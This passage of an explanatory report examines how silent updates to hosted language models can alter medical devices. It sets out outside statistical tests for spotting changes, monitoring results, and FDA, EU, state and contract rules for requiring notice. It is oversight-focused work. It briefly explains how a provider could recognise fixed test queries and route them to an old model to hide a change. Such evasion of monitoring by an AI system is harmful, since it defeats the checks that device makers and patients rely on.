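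Public notice is still necessary. Outsiders know how long the 2025 faults lasted, and how many requests they affected, because Anthropic published the figures. A hospital that buys from several device makers could also use a public notice to discover that two of its products depend on the same faulty model.

People who ask a general chatbot about their health also receive only public notice of updates, and no device maker tests those updates for them. When OpenAI changes how ChatGPT responds to someone in distress, that person can learn of it only from OpenAI's announcements or news reports. MedTech Dive notes that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's authority, and Owens considers them one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health.

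## Detecting an undisclosed update from outside

A device maker can look for signs of an undisclosed update in the model's answers. It saves the answers to a set of prompts, sends the same prompts again later, and checks whether one unchanged model could have given both sets of answers. This works even if the old model is no longer available.

Some answers will differ by chance, so the device maker needs a statistical test to tell whether the differences are too large to be chance. The test can raise a false alarm about an unchanged model or miss a real change. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when the model is unchanged. They call the chance of detecting a real change the test's power.

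### Comparing simple features of the text

A test can compare simple features of the answers, such as length, without considering their meaning. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) did this in *You've Changed* with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible length, they calculated the share of old answers and the share of new answers with at most that many words, then took the largest difference between the two shares. If 40% of the old answers and 55% of the new ones had 100 words or fewer, the difference at 100 words would be 15 percentage points. With 22,000 answers in each set, chance alone would produce a largest difference above about 1.3 points in 5% of tests.

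The researchers had five older OpenAI models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. Word counts distinguished the models about as well as more elaborate measures of style. Because testing many features at once makes a false alarm more likely, the researchers divided the 5% limit by the number of tests (a Bonferroni correction).

They also told Llama 3, in its system prompt, to ignore a description of itself as "the darkest and saddest LLM ever". The 3,000 book reviews it then wrote looked normal, but their average sentiment score, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.42 instead of 0.58. A similar instruction to ignore a description of itself as the "brightest and happiest" model also lowered the score, to 0.48. The test detected both changes, but nobody could have guessed the second instruction from the scores.

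The method is much weaker when only a few answers come from a different model. Dima and colleagues mixed texts from one OpenAI model with texts from its successor. With 22,000 texts in each set, comparing word counts always detected a 3% difference in the mixture and never a 1% difference. If only 1% of the answers change, the gap can grow by at most one point, which is less than the 1.3 points needed. The researchers had only 22,000 texts from each model, so the two sets must have shared most of their texts, and results in real use would be less clear-cut. A routing fault like the one that affected 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in early August 2025 would be too rare for this test to detect.

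### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the words themselves, which takes far fewer answers. The test has four steps:

1. Collect about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the original model, and the same number from the service under test.
2. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, position by position, and count the matches. "Take one tablet daily" and "take one tablet nightly" match in three of four positions.
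3. Calculate the difference between the two sets: the average match within the first set, plus the average match within the second, minus twice the average match between them. If the same model wrote both sets, the result should be close to zero.
4. Shuffle the answers between the sets many times and recalculate. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the models differ.

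In experiments with open-weight models, the test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting reduced numerical precision and watermarks (hidden patterns that identify text as AI-written). Its power was much lower for a switch to 16-bit numbers, a mild reduction in precision. It could also detect extra training on computer code from the way Llama 3 continued Wikipedia articles. This fits Usama and Qadir's finding that training on one subject changes answers about others.

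Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints that served versions of Meta's Llama in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint was a particular model served by a particular company, and 11 of them gave answers that did not match those from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and Together AI's passed them all. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

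These results show a mismatch with the original, but they don't establish that the service changed over time, because a company could have served an altered version from the first day. A mismatch also doesn't always mean worse answers. On programming problems, the measured distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference between their accuracy scores.

Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has the original weights of their hosted models, so a device maker has to compare a model's current answers with ones it saved earlier. If it buys access through another company, it can also compare that company's service with the provider's own on the same day. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*. They repeatedly ask a model to pick something simple, such as a letter, number or colour, because models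 differ in which options they pick most often. An audit takes 250 requests and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents on the four models they priced. It usually detected substitutions among 16 recent models.

### Tracking the probabilities of single words

Some services return the answer along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely candidates for each word. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to detect updates because they can change even when the chosen word stays the same.

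One test is to send the model a single letter, "x", and request only the first word or word fragment of the reply, along with the probabilities of the candidates for it. Noise from the provider's servers makes these probabilities fluctuate, so the tester repeats the request ten times before and ten times after a possible change. For each candidate, the tester averages the logarithm of its probability in each set and calculates how far that average has moved, then averages these distances across candidates. As in model equality testing, the tester then shuffles the results between the two sets to see how large a difference could arise by chance.

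The method's sensitivity was tested on 290 altered versions of five open-weight models. Given one altered and one unaltered model, the method gave the altered one the higher score about 92% of the time, compared with 67% for model equality testing. The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but every method had difficulty detecting small LoRA updates. Hourly tests for a year would cost $0.14 at the assumed GPT-4.1 prices, versus $146 for model equality testing and $332 for a set of 100 algebra questions.

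Only 23% of the accessible endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned the probabilities this method needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without them. It uses prompts on which two possible first words are almost exactly tied for most likely, so the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, even at temperature zero. A tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, after which the model always gives the same word.

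One test for undisclosed updates sends short random prompts to an endpoint three times each and keeps any that produce more than one answer. It found at least one such prompt on 78% of the 131 endpoints searched. The test then records 50 answers to each of five prompts, and each later check needs only three new answers per prompt.

### What monitoring of commercial services found

The table gives the results for commercial services. The annual costs are for hourly checks.

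| Method | Endpoints | Period | Endpoints with a mismatch or suspected change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 31 | Summer 2024 | 11 (35%) differed from Meta's weights | Under $1 per test |
| Word probabilities | 189 | More than four months in 2025 | 29 (15%) changed at least once | $0.14 a year |
| Near-tied prompts | 53 | 23 days | 8 (15%) changed | $0.52 a year |

In the probability study, Chauvin and colleagues counted 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They counted only shifts far outside an endpoint's usual variation, so they probably missed smaller ones. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

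Only one of the eight changes on near-tied prompts had a direct public explanation. Together AI recorded in its changelog that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger model. The same changelog may help explain two of the other changes. This study covered only inexpensive endpoints, so its results may not apply to the models a device maker would choose.

Most of the evidence concerns open-weight models, which accounted for 34 of the 37 changes in the probability study. Chauvin and colleagues found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. At the average rate for all providers, they would have found about six. This is good evidence that OpenAI kept the weights of those models stable in 2025, and it strengthens the case for pinning a snapshot.

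In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), researchers used a GPT-4o snapshot from August 2024 to evaluate AI agents. The effect they were studying was strong in May but exactly zero in all eight repeat runs in June. They call a silent update the only plausible explanation, but zeros in every run could also mean that their own software had stopped reading the replies correctly.

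*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes in more detail a model that changed between June and August while keeping the same name. One part of the bias the researchers were measuring halved, while a related part did not change. The model also began refusing two questions about animals. It used extended reasoning on 59% of runs in June and on all runs in the later configuration. The researchers conclude that pinning a model's weights does not pin its behavior.

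*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that studies like these are hard to compare because researchers often do not report the smallest change they could have detected. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) uses a better design for a GPT-4.1 snapshot, comparing how much its results change over a longer period with how much they vary within five weeks. This snapshot was the only one of the four models in the original audit still offered under the same name.

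### Rerunning a clinical test every night

None of these methods measures whether a medical device still works. *FDA Strategy for Foundation Models, Gen AI, LLMs, AI Scribes, and Beyond* (2024), by the consultancy Innolitics, proposed a direct test. It described software that would use a Llama model on another company's cloud to label CT scans from their attached text, for example as chest scans or scans that used contrast dye. Every night, the software would label a fixed set of cases, and it would pass if its sensitivity and specificity were both above 0.9.

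Innolitics planned two sets of cases. For the main set of 200, two radiology technicians and a language model would each work out the correct labels, and a radiologist would settle disagreements. A language model alone would label the second set of 2,000.

A nightly test would quickly reveal a model that had stopped working, but a small decline is much harder to see. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 87%, and the device maker wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall with false alarms in 5% of tests. If it uses different cases before and after, the number it needs each time is:

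n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the two scores vary by chance, and 0.03 is the fall in accuracy.

By the same calculation, 200 cases would reveal the fall only about 16% of the time, and 2,000 cases about 85% of the time. The larger set is big enough, but errors in its machine-written labels could hide a decline or create a false one. Running the 200 cases ten times would produce 2,000 answers but still cover only 200 cases, so it would not solve the problem.

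A fixed pass mark doesn't reliably show whether a device has changed. If the pass mark is 90% sensitivity, a device whose sensitivity fell from 96% to 92% would still pass, although it was missing twice as many cases as before. A device whose true sensitivity had always been 90% would fail about half the time. To detect a change, the device maker has to compare each night's result with the original result as well as with the pass mark.

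Using the same cases every night makes that comparison much more efficient. Cases that the model gets right both times, or wrong both times, no longer add to the uncertainty. Only the cases that switch matter:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × share of cases that switch / 0.03²

If an update changes 4% of cases from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, 5% of cases switch and accuracy falls by three points. The device maker needs about 435 cases to detect that fall. If 7% get worse and 4% get better, accuracy falls by the same amount, but 11% of cases switch and the device maker needs about 960. Randomness in the model's answers also makes cases switch, so testing a noisy model takes more cases.

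Daily testing with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 18 alarms a year for an unchanged model, and staff would soon stop taking them seriously. A Bonferroni correction for 365 tests would keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5%, but would raise the number of cases required from 1,770 to about 4,900, or from 435 to about 1,200 with pairing.

The device maker could instead confirm each alarm with a second, separate set of cases. That would reduce false alarms to about one a year, but it would also lower the chance of detecting the three-point fall on a given night from 80% to 64%.

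Some tests, such as Usama and Qadir's leakage test, are designed to be run repeatedly. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) applies the same principle to changes in a model's behaviour, keeping the chance of a false alarm at or below 5% however many nights the test runs. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) combines this approach with a way to choose which cases to mark, which would help if doctors had to judge the answers.

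The FDA has not adopted the nightly test as policy, although Innolitics still supports it.

### What outside tests can miss

If a change starts at a random time of day, the device will run on the altered model for 12 hours on average before the next nightly test. At 1,000 requests a day, it will have given about 500 answers by then, and it will give more if that test misses the change. Hourly tests shorten the wait, but researchers often need several readings to distinguish a lasting change from noise.

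An alarm also gives little indication of its cause. Miao and colleagues found that a different system prompt or other setting could make their test reject the correct model. They acknowledge that such a test cannot distinguish a substitute model from a change in the surrounding software. At one provider, Chauvin and colleagues found that the displayed text had changed but the probabilities had not. They think this was a superficial change in how the software splits text into words. A device maker that suspended its product after every such alarm would often do so unnecessarily.

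Missing a real change is more dangerous than a false alarm. A test that sends the letter "x" and measures the reply would probably miss a new filter that blocks questions about overdoses, however precise the measurement. Rare faults are also hard to catch. If a device maker had sent Claude Sonnet 4 one test request an hour from August 5 to August 29, 2025, about five of the 576 requests would have gone to the wrong servers.

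A provider could also recognise the test. The same 200 cases every night would be easy to spot, and the provider could hide a change by sending them to the old model. Even without bad intent, a service that stores replies to save money might return last month's answer to a repeated question, making the device appear unchanged. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses queries that do not stand out as tests, but its method needs a local copy of the authentic model. For a hosted model, the device maker could mix new test cases with ordinary traffic, though it would then lose some of the benefit of pairing.

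It makes sense to use both kinds of test. An hourly check of probabilities or near-tied prompts costs almost nothing and can trigger a full clinical test within hours of a change to the weights. A regular clinical test is still necessary because filters can change without affecting the hourly check. The clinical test should include separate groups of cases for the most dangerous errors.

### What a provider could add

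Providers could strengthen outside tests by returning word probabilities. But researchers have used these probabilities to work out confidential details of a model's design, which gives providers some reason to withhold them. A provider might still give them to device makers under contract, or return them only for an agreed set of test prompts.

A signed version identifier would help more. With each reply, the provider would send short codes identifying the weights, filters and serving software that produced it. The codes need not reveal what those parts contain. The provider would sign them with a private key, and the device maker would use the matching public key to check that nobody had altered them on the way. This would be particularly useful when the model reaches the device through another company's cloud.

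The device maker could store the codes with its records and check every reply for a new one, which would require no statistics. If only the filter code changed, the device maker would know which tests to run first. It could also hold back answers with an unfamiliar code until it had tested the new version. It could then catch some silent updates before a doctor saw the result.

The benefit depends on where the codes come from. If each of Anthropic's servers had calculated its code from the software it was running in August 2025, the misrouted replies would have carried a different code from the one customers expected, and customers could have identified every affected reply. If the router had attached the code for the model the customer requested, the replies would have looked normal even with a valid signature, because a signature only verifies who issued the code.

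Cryptographic proofs could reduce reliance on the provider's word by showing that a particular model produced an answer, but they are still too slow for ordinary use. Chauvin and colleagues cite one method that takes several minutes to prove a result from a model with 13 billion weights. Faster methods exist, but they also need the provider's cooperation, and a proof about the weights would not cover a separate filter that blocked or replaced the answer.

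## What could legally bind a provider

Suppose a device maker proves that an overnight change to a hosted model took its product outside the limits in its PCCP. The FDA can act against the device maker, whose product it authorised. Whether anyone can act against the model's provider depends on other laws and on the agreements the provider has signed.

### Why a PCCP binds only the device maker

The FDA's quality rules treat finished devices and their components differently. Section 820.3 of the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, defines a component to include software "intended to be included as part of the finished, packaged, and labeled device".

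A hosted model fits that definition loosely. It is software, and a device maker that builds on it intends it to be part of the product. But the model is not packaged with the device. It stays on the provider's computers, and the device maker buys access to it, much as it might buy tests from an outside laboratory.

Whether a hosted model counts as a component or a service makes little difference to the provider. If it is a component, the provider is exempt because the FDA's quality rules "do not apply to manufacturers of components or parts" (eCFR, section 820.1). The FDA only encourages those manufacturers to consider the rules. If the model is a service, the provider still doesn't make a finished device. In both cases the device maker has to control what it buys, and only the device maker has made a commitment to the FDA under section 515C.

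The FDA chose to exempt component makers. When it replaced its old quality rules, it wrote in *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) that it was keeping their scope. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act counts a component of a device as a device, so the agency could try to extend the rules to component makers by regulation. That would be easiest for a part with an obvious medical purpose, such as the tip of a catheter. The provider of a general-purpose model could object that it never intended a medical use, since a product's intended use determines whether it is a device.

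A provider can lose this protection through its own marketing. The FDA treats blood tubing as a finished device when its maker labels it and sells it separately to hospitals for a health purpose. If OpenAI advertised one of its health care model configurations to hospitals as a way to diagnose patients, it would probably become a device maker, and the FDA could hold it to a PCCP of its own. If OpenAI instead sold the same configuration to software developers who made the medical claims, the developers would be the device makers.

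A prosecutor might also argue, more speculatively, that a provider whose update took a device outside its change control plan had caused the device to become adulterated, which the Act prohibits. This theory is untested, and it would punish the provider for breaking a plan it had probably never seen.

Lenz thinks the FDA may need new legal powers to carry out the ideas for post-release controls in its August 2026 discussion paper. Under existing law, the FDA can put pressure on the device maker, for example by refusing to authorise a plan unless the maker's agreement with its supplier requires notice of changes. Congress would probably have to act before the FDA could inspect a general-purpose provider's records of changes, require the provider to announce updates, or fine it for a silent update.

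Congress could limit such a duty to providers that have agreed to supply an authorised device, so that no company would be liable for products it had never heard of. But a provider could then escape the duty by turning medical customers away.

### How the EU AI Act treats a changed device

The EU's AI Act regulates both the medical device and the general-purpose model inside it. It calls both the device maker and the model's developer a "provider", which makes its rules easy to misread.

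Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally counts as high-risk under the Act, because EU device law already requires an outside body to assess it before sale. After a "substantial modification", the device needs a new assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains the definition in Article 3(23). A modification is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee or plan it and it does one of two things:

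- It affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, such as those on accuracy and human oversight.
- It alters the intended purpose for which the system was assessed.

Article 43(4) adds an exemption for systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system is not substantial if the device maker determined it in advance and recorded it in the technical documentation for the first assessment. This exemption resembles a PCCP, but Afdideh and colleagues note that no EU instrument yet sets up an equivalent procedure. Khan and Saeed (2026) add in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description has to be.

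It is also unclear whether a provider's update could qualify. CERRE gives the example of a recruitment software vendor that replaces the general-purpose model in its product with a newer version, which significantly affects the product's accuracy. Replacing the model does not mean the software has "continued to learn" in the ordinary sense. CERRE thinks the answer depends partly on which changes the vendor anticipated in its first assessment. A device maker therefore has good reason to describe future model changes broadly, although assessors would learn little from a very broad description about what they were accepting.

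Khan and Saeed favour a stricter reading, under which retraining is substantial whenever it alters the clinically relevant performance recorded in the documentation. In their example, a company sells a chatbot that decides how urgently patients need care. The developer of the underlying model retrains that model, and the chatbot starts to rank patients differently although the company has changed nothing. The company then has to repeat its tests, notify the assessment body, seek a new assessment and return to the last validated version in the meantime.

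That last step may be impossible with a hosted model, because the provider may already have withdrawn the old version. The strict reading protects patients better than a lenient one, but it puts the whole burden on the company that didn't make the change.

CERRE prefers to keep routine updates out of the regime, because companies might otherwise avoid improving their products. It suggests that regulators could periodically review a series of updates together, so that small changes don't add up unnoticed. Some of CERRE's members would benefit from lighter rules, but the suggestion addresses a weakness of judging each update alone. The FDA addresses the same problem by having makers compare each new version with the original.

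None of these rules applies to medical devices yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) dates the amendment's entry into force to July 27. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk requirements will apply from August 2, 2028, to AI in products covered by existing safety laws. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products. The European Commission may waive some requirements where device law provides equivalent protection, so some may never apply to medical devices.

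Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* explains that high-risk systems already on the market stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. Orrick gives the cut-off date as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems, whereas Slaughter and May found that the provisions still referred to August 2, 2026. Whichever date applies, a provider that replaced the model inside an older device might end the device's exemption before its maker knew about the change.

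### EU duties on the model's provider

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under Article 53, the provider must document its model, keep that documentation current, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most capable models, including assessing "systemic" risks and reporting serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

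The duty to keep information up to date is the closest current law comes to requiring providers to tell device makers about an update. It is a weak duty, because a description of a model's architecture and intended tasks can remain accurate after the provider retrains the model to change its tone or tightens a filter. CERRE finds that the Act contains little on how companies along the supply chain should notify one another of modifications.

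That silence can cause trouble even when everyone follows the rules. CERRE describes a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk from surgery, and another company's program uses the estimate to set how easily its ward alarm sounds. The first company retrains its program under a change plan it declared beforehand, and the estimates become more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm may work less well as a result, because its maker tested it with the old estimates. The Act has no clear procedure for warning that maker.

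In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how providers can meet their duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. For a model with systemic risk, a signatory gives the EU's AI Office a report on the dangers it has assessed and why it considers them acceptable. It must update the report if it has reason to think this justification no longer holds, for instance because further training has materially changed the model's capabilities. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

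This puts the test before the release, as an FDA modification protocol does. But it covers risks on the scale of help with weapons of mass destruction, major cyberattacks and loss of human control, so it leaves device makers with the same gap as the companies' own capability thresholds. The full report also goes to the AI Office, while device makers see at most a published summary.

Article 25(4) may be more useful to a device maker. It requires a supplier of tools, services or components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's maker on the information, technical access and help the supplier will provide. A device maker could use this to ask for notice of model changes. Another part of the article releases the original provider of a general-purpose system from certain duties to cooperate if the provider has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. CERRE considers it unclear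 whether such a provider would still have a component supplier's duties.

Such an agreement may be hard to get. Khan and Saeed warn that a device maker may have no contractual way to get documentation from an uncooperative provider, especially one outside the EU, yet must still meet all the requirements for the finished device. They advise makers to demand the documentation as a condition of purchase.

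### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a report on its website before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

The report contains the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from these developers for each violation.

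SB 53 explicitly mentions updates, but it would do little for a device maker. The developer can publish the report on the day of release, which leaves no time for testing. The report does not have to describe how the model's answers differ from the previous version's. The law also leaves it to large developers to set out how they determine that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Since the law is mainly about catastrophic risk, a developer could reasonably decide that changes such as fewer bullet points in answers, a new filter or a cheaper router do not qualify. The law does not cover a model trained with less computing power than its threshold, however many medical products use it.

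New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

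A 72-hour deadline is shorter than the weeks that Anthropic's customers waited for an explanation in 2025. But the law defines incidents by their connection to catastrophic harm, so misrouted requests that spoiled some medical summaries would not normally count. The report would also go to the state, not the device maker.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

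1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and while customers use them.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

In December the companies agreed to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

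The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms as telling companies to police themselves. The signatories and the administration disagree about how much it achieved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks described companies as "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text allows that lawmakers may eventually turn the measures into law.

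An auditor could still help device makers by comparing a provider's record of model changes with what the provider told its customers. Checking controls over a model in use should involve looking at that record. But the accord focuses on cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, and models that break into other systems, so a provider could pass its audit without testing any medical tasks. Because each provider hires its own auditor, the audit's value will also depend on what the auditor is allowed to see and publish.

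Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories, although both sell access to other companies' models through their clouds. An audit of only the model's developer could therefore miss a fault that affects some clouds more than others, as Anthropic's misrouting did.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could include a standard notice for model updates.

### What a contract can require

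A contract is the only instrument here that can specify one device, one model and the exact changes that matter. It could legally oblige the provider to give advance notice and early access to new versions.

Companies that sell hosted models and cloud services promise much less in their standard terms. They usually reserve the right to change what they sell, and firmly commit to giving notice mainly when they discontinue something. Their clearest commitments are in technical documents. Anthropic, for example, promises there to keep named versions fixed, but it can still change its router and safety filters.

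Standard terms also tend to limit damages, often to about what the customer paid over the previous year. Take a small device maker that spends $50,000 a year on a model. After a silent update it retests its product on 435 cases, as in the earlier example of a paired test, and a doctor paid $200 an hour spends half an hour on each:

435 × 0.5 × $200 = $43,500

One round of tests would use up most of the limit, even before counting lost sales or compensation to patients. Lawyers' fees would probably use up the rest. The maker would also have to prove that the provider had changed the model, which is difficult from the outside.

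A better clause would set a payment for each day that notice was late, so the maker wouldn't have to prove its loss. It would define a change by its effect on an agreed set of test questions as well as by which part the provider altered. It would also require the provider to keep records of which version answered each request, because without them the maker could neither prove a breach nor warn the right doctors.

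Every contract in the supply chain needs a clause requiring notice of model changes. Khan and Saeed's chatbot example includes a clause that requires the seller to tell the hospital when the underlying model changes. The seller can keep that promise only if the model's developer tells the seller first. A device maker that reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock buys the service from Amazon, so it may have no direct claim against Anthropic for a change Anthropic made.

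A published promise can also have legal force outside a contract. Federal law prohibits deceptive business practices, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could investigate a provider that secretly altered a snapshot it had promised to keep fixed. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman is one of the leaders of the White House's AI task force. The task force later agreed the accord's deadlines with the companies. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. This rule could discourage clear promises, because a provider that never promised stability doesn't deceive anyone by changing its model.

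### Software updates for cars

Car makers also update the software in cars people already own, sometimes over the air while the car is parked. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, governs these updates in the EU, Japan and other places that have adopted it. The United States has not adopted it, because its car makers certify their own vehicles.

A manufacturer first needs a certificate for its software update management system, meaning the procedures and records it uses for every update. An approval authority or its technical service examines the system, and the certificate lasts no more than three years. For each update, the manufacturer then has to:

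- identify the software versions before and after the update, and the vehicles that will receive it
- check that the update is compatible with those vehicles' current configuration
- assess whether it affects any system the authority has approved, or any other function needed for safe driving
- obtain an extension or a new approval if it affects the approval
- tell the owner what will change before installing an update over the air, and make sure that a failed installation leaves the car with its old software or in a safe state.

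If the manufacturer does not comply, the authority can withdraw its approval, which bars the manufacturer from selling new vehicles of that type. In the EU, the Commission can also impose fines of up to €30,000 for each non-compliant vehicle.

The regulator doesn't need to examine every update, because it has examined the process that produces them. It can rely on that process because the company that sends an update is the one that could lose its approval. Suppliers write much of the software in a car. A supplier of braking software, for example, can't update the cars itself and normally passes a new version to the manufacturer, which tests it and decides whether to install it.

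A device maker that moves between pinned snapshots is much like the car manufacturer, but after a silent update it is more like a manufacturer whose brake supplier changed the software in every car overnight.

A regulator could ask a model provider to meet part of the car rule by identifying its versions, keeping records, giving notice and preserving a way to return to the old version. The provider could not check compatibility with every product built on its model, because it doesn't know what most of them do. Each device maker would still have to check compatibility with its own device.

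### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Whom it binds | To what | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Device maker | Only the listed changes, tested as agreed | FDA | Seizure or an injunction, among others |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules (August 2028 for devices) | Device maker | New assessment after a substantial modification | Assessment bodies and national authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
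| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model provider | Current documentation, and risk assessment for the most capable models | AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | A report with each new or substantially modified model | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York's RAISE Act (January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Similar reports, and serious incidents within 72 hours | State oversight office and attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
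| White House accord | Six signatories | Internal controls and outside audits | Auditors the companies hire, and their boards | None in law |
| Contract | The companies that sign it | Whatever they agree | The customer | Damages, usually with a limit |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | Vehicle manufacturer | A certified process for all updates | Approval authority | Loss of approval |

Several of these instruments bind model providers and carry potentially large fines. But no public rule clearly requires a provider to warn a device maker before an ordinary update changes the model's answers, and at present only a contract can require that.

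### Are contracts and market pressure enough?

Those who would leave the matter to the market can point out that OpenAI and Anthropic offered fixed snapshots because customers wanted stable products, not because a law required it. When Chauvin and colleagues monitored 19 of OpenAI's endpoints in 2025, they found no suspected changes. Contracts are also faster to write than legislation and easier to correct. A legislature defining a model update in 2023 would probably have included changes to weights, but might have left out routers and reasoning settings, which later caused some of the worst problems.

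A legal duty also has drawbacks. A broad one could overwhelm device makers with notices. Some providers might forbid medical use altogether in response, and they already have a reason to do so in the EU, which partly exempts providers that rule out high-risk uses.

Market pressure works best when customers can tell a good product from a bad one, and silent updates are hard to detect. A provider that investigates its faults and publishes the results may lose customers to one that keeps quiet. Small device makers have the least bargaining power, although their patients may face the same danger as a large company's. Patients aren't parties to the contract, and paying the device maker months later doesn't help someone who received a wrong dose.

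Contracts are better suited to setting medical tests and pass marks, since those differ from one device to the next. The case for legislation is strongest for a few duties that do not depend on the device: identifying each version, keeping records of changes, notifying customers who have registered an authorised device of planned changes, and reporting faults quickly with a list of the affected requests. Penalties should apply to late or false notices. A provider that discovers a fault by accident and reports it promptly should not face the same penalty as one that hides it, because that would give providers less reason to look for faults.

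Legislation could take years, but in the meantime the FDA can influence providers through device makers. If the agency consistently declined to authorise a PCCP for a hosted model without the provider's written promise to give notice of model changes, every device maker that wanted such a plan would have to ask for that clause. A provider can easily ignore one small company's request, but might find it simpler to add the clause to its standard terms if dozens asked.
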